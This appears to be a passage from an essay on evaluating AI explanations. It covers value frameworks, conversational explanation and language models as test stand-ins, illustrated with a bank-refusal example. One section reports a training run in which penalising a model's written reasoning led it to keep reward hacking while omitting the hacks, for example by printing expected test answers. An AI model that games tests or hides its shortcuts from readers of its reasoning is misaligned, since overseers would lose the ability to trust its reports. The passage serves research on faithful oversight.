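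| What the customer receives | Average payoff for customers like the broker | Average payoff for customers like Mary |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The page | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The page and a note on which shortfalls time will correct | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Averaged over many customers with different files, the page is worth 0.2 to customers like the broker and nothing to customers like Mary. The values are reversed for the note. For Mary's own file, the best choice is to borrow elsewhere with or without the page.

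An explanation can also do harm. If customers like Mary wrongly conclude from the page that waiting will fix everything, they will all apply again and average 0.4, which is 0.1 less than without the page.

Guo and colleagues distinguish three values that an evaluator can estimate:

- **The theoretic value** is the most that anyone could gain from using all the information about each case. In the example it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It depends only on the decision, so an evaluator can calculate it before choosing an explanation.
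- **The human-complementary value** is how much of that information people's unaided decisions do not already reflect. In the example it is also 0.2, because without the page every customer makes the same choice.
- **The behavioural value** is what people actually gain in an experiment that gives the explanation to some of them and not to others.

They also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. Software computes the explanation from the input and the model's output. The ideal decision-maker already has both and knows how they relate to the state of the world. An ideal customer could look at her own file and average 0.7 without the page. Explanations therefore help people only because they have limits. Some people cannot extract the relevant information from the case, and others have the right beliefs but choose badly. So the usefulness of an explanation depends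 on its audience, and even a theorist who thinks that explanation itself does not depend on the audience can accept this.

An explanation is not useful for a decision it would not change, as in the example of Bob's milk. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians did not want the tool to interpret the cause, because they would give the same treatment regardless. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was designed to support.

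### Two experiments with different results

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments, including the one on deceptive hotel reviews. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, and the researchers tested four kinds of explanation, including some by human experts.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +10 |
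| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

The difference makes sense given how people did without help. They were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided decisions reflected only about a fifth of the available information. With the book and beer reviews, people's own judgements already reflected almost all the relevant information in the explanations. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. They suggest first having a few people try a task without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people miss. They also cite a meta-analysis of studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly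 improve the decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations.

The results depend on the payoffs, which somebody has to choose. If borrowing elsewhere were worth only 0.3, customers without the page would do better to apply again, which would average 0.4. The page would then raise the average for customers like the broker to 0.58, a gain of 0.18. Customers who wrongly believed that waiting would fix everything would lose nothing, because they would do what they should have done anyway. When the right payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the value across a range of payoffs and reporting the worst case.

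An explanation can also look valuable because people were choosing poorly without it. Suppose borrowing elsewhere is again worth 0.5, but customers without the page are too hopeful and all reapply. A page that merely discouraged them would raise their average from 0.4 to 0.5, but so would one sentence giving the success rate. An evaluator should therefore give both groups that sentence before testing the page.

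The method also needs a state of the world that the evaluator can establish, such as whether the bank will approve an application. But Mary and the bank may disagree about whether its refusal was unfair, which would make it harder to score how well the page helps her contest the decision.

### When the explanation is a conversation

In the tests described so far, the explanation was fixed, but people can now ask a system follow-up questions. Mathur and Desai imagine a student, Kimi, who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and each time receives the same correct explanation from an AI tutor. She is misreading which term to isolate first, and a human tutor would probably have noticed and tried something else. Mathur and Desai argue that evaluators should study the whole exchange, including how the system responds when an explanation fails.

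*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should take the initiative in such conversations. In agentic interpretability, a model keeps track of what a person knows and finds confusing over several turns, and uses this to help them form a more accurate picture of how it behaves. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine the model's internals. It sets out a research programme and does not report experiments.

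Their proposed tests resemble those for fixed explanations. If the aim is to learn about the model, the person should be able to predict its outputs on new examples. For example, a person might learn through conversation that a model that rates answers as good or bad rates flowery ones more highly. The tester then shows the person new answers and compares their predictions with the model's ratings. If the aim is to improve the model, the tester checks whether it behaves better after changes based on the conversation. Kim and colleagues recognise that this second test may measure only the improvement, which other methods might achieve without anyone understanding the model better.

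Conversations are harder to compare than pages because each person's questions partly determine the explanation. Kim and colleagues call this problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and think it makes controlled comparisons and replication exceptionally difficult. But even if no two customers have the same conversation, the bank can give them all the same test. It could randomly assign some customers to a chatbot and others to the page, then ask everyone what would happen if they waited seven months.

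That would show whether the chatbot was useful, but not whether it was faithful. Kim and colleagues note that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, just as native speakers can speak fluently without being able to state the rules of grammar. A model might also deceive people deliberately. Kim and colleagues think inspective methods may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internal workings, then comparing its answers with the effects of the changes.

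### When written reasoning omits the shortcut

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may take this text as an explanation of the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

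Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of this small run, which was not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was giving up the shortcuts.

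*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's comparison with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change, although one small run is not enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

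The reasoning became less faithful because training targeted the text itself. Google could detect this only because it also examined the solutions. A bank might create a similar problem if it trained a chatbot to avoid explanations customers complain about. Complaints would fall whether the chatbot explained refusals better or stopped mentioning the reasons customers disliked.

### Language models in the explainee's place

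Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as stand-ins. Kim and colleagues recommend this as a check during development, although they ultimately aim to teach real people.

Guo and colleagues tested explanations of a network's internal workings using a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of a person. They trained two networks, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break each network's internal activity into separate features. Qwen3-14B then had to decide, from an input and the most important features, whether the network had learned from toxic comments. Seeing one or two features did not improve its accuracy on average, while seeing five improved it by 4 percentage points. An ideal decision-maker could have got nearly all the useful information from three features,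 so Qwen3-14B left much of it unused, though a person might have used more or less of it.

*Agentic-imodels* (2026) also uses language models to test how interpretable other models are. It reports a strong correlation between scores on these tests and later performance, but leaves open how well the tests measure what humans can interpret. The project is mainly about models that AI agents will read, so a language model is the intended audience rather than a stand-in for humans.

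There are good reasons to doubt that a language model can stand in for Mary. Its training data almost certainly explained what a credit inquiry is, so it could use the page as the broker does and pass a test that Mary would fail. The bank could instruct it to act as though it lacked that information, but the information might still affect its answers. A good stand-in would also have to reproduce people's less rational responses, such as doing better when somebody highlights words at random.

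The bank could find out by giving several versions of the page to both customers and a language model and asking them the same questions. If the same versions help both the most, the bank could use the model to reject weak drafts. It would need to repeat the comparison for customers with different knowledge, because the model's answers may predict how well the broker does but not how well Mary does.

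### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation that concludes only that an explanation "works" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. Nyrup and Robinson's definition of explainability suggests five things that a report should name. For the bank's page, the entries might be these:

| What to name | Example |
|---|---|
| The audience | Refused applicants with no knowledge of lending |
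| The purpose | To decide whether to apply again or borrow elsewhere |
| The inferences needed | Which shortfalls time will correct, and whether waiting seven months will be enough |
| The information supplied | The applicant's three values, the values needed, and a note on how each one changes |
| Who supplies it | The bank, through a printed page, with no adviser or chatbot |

The report should also give separate results for audiences with different knowledge. If half the bank's customers were like the broker and half were like Mary, the original page would have an average value of 0.1, but its value would be 0.2 for one half and 0 for the other.
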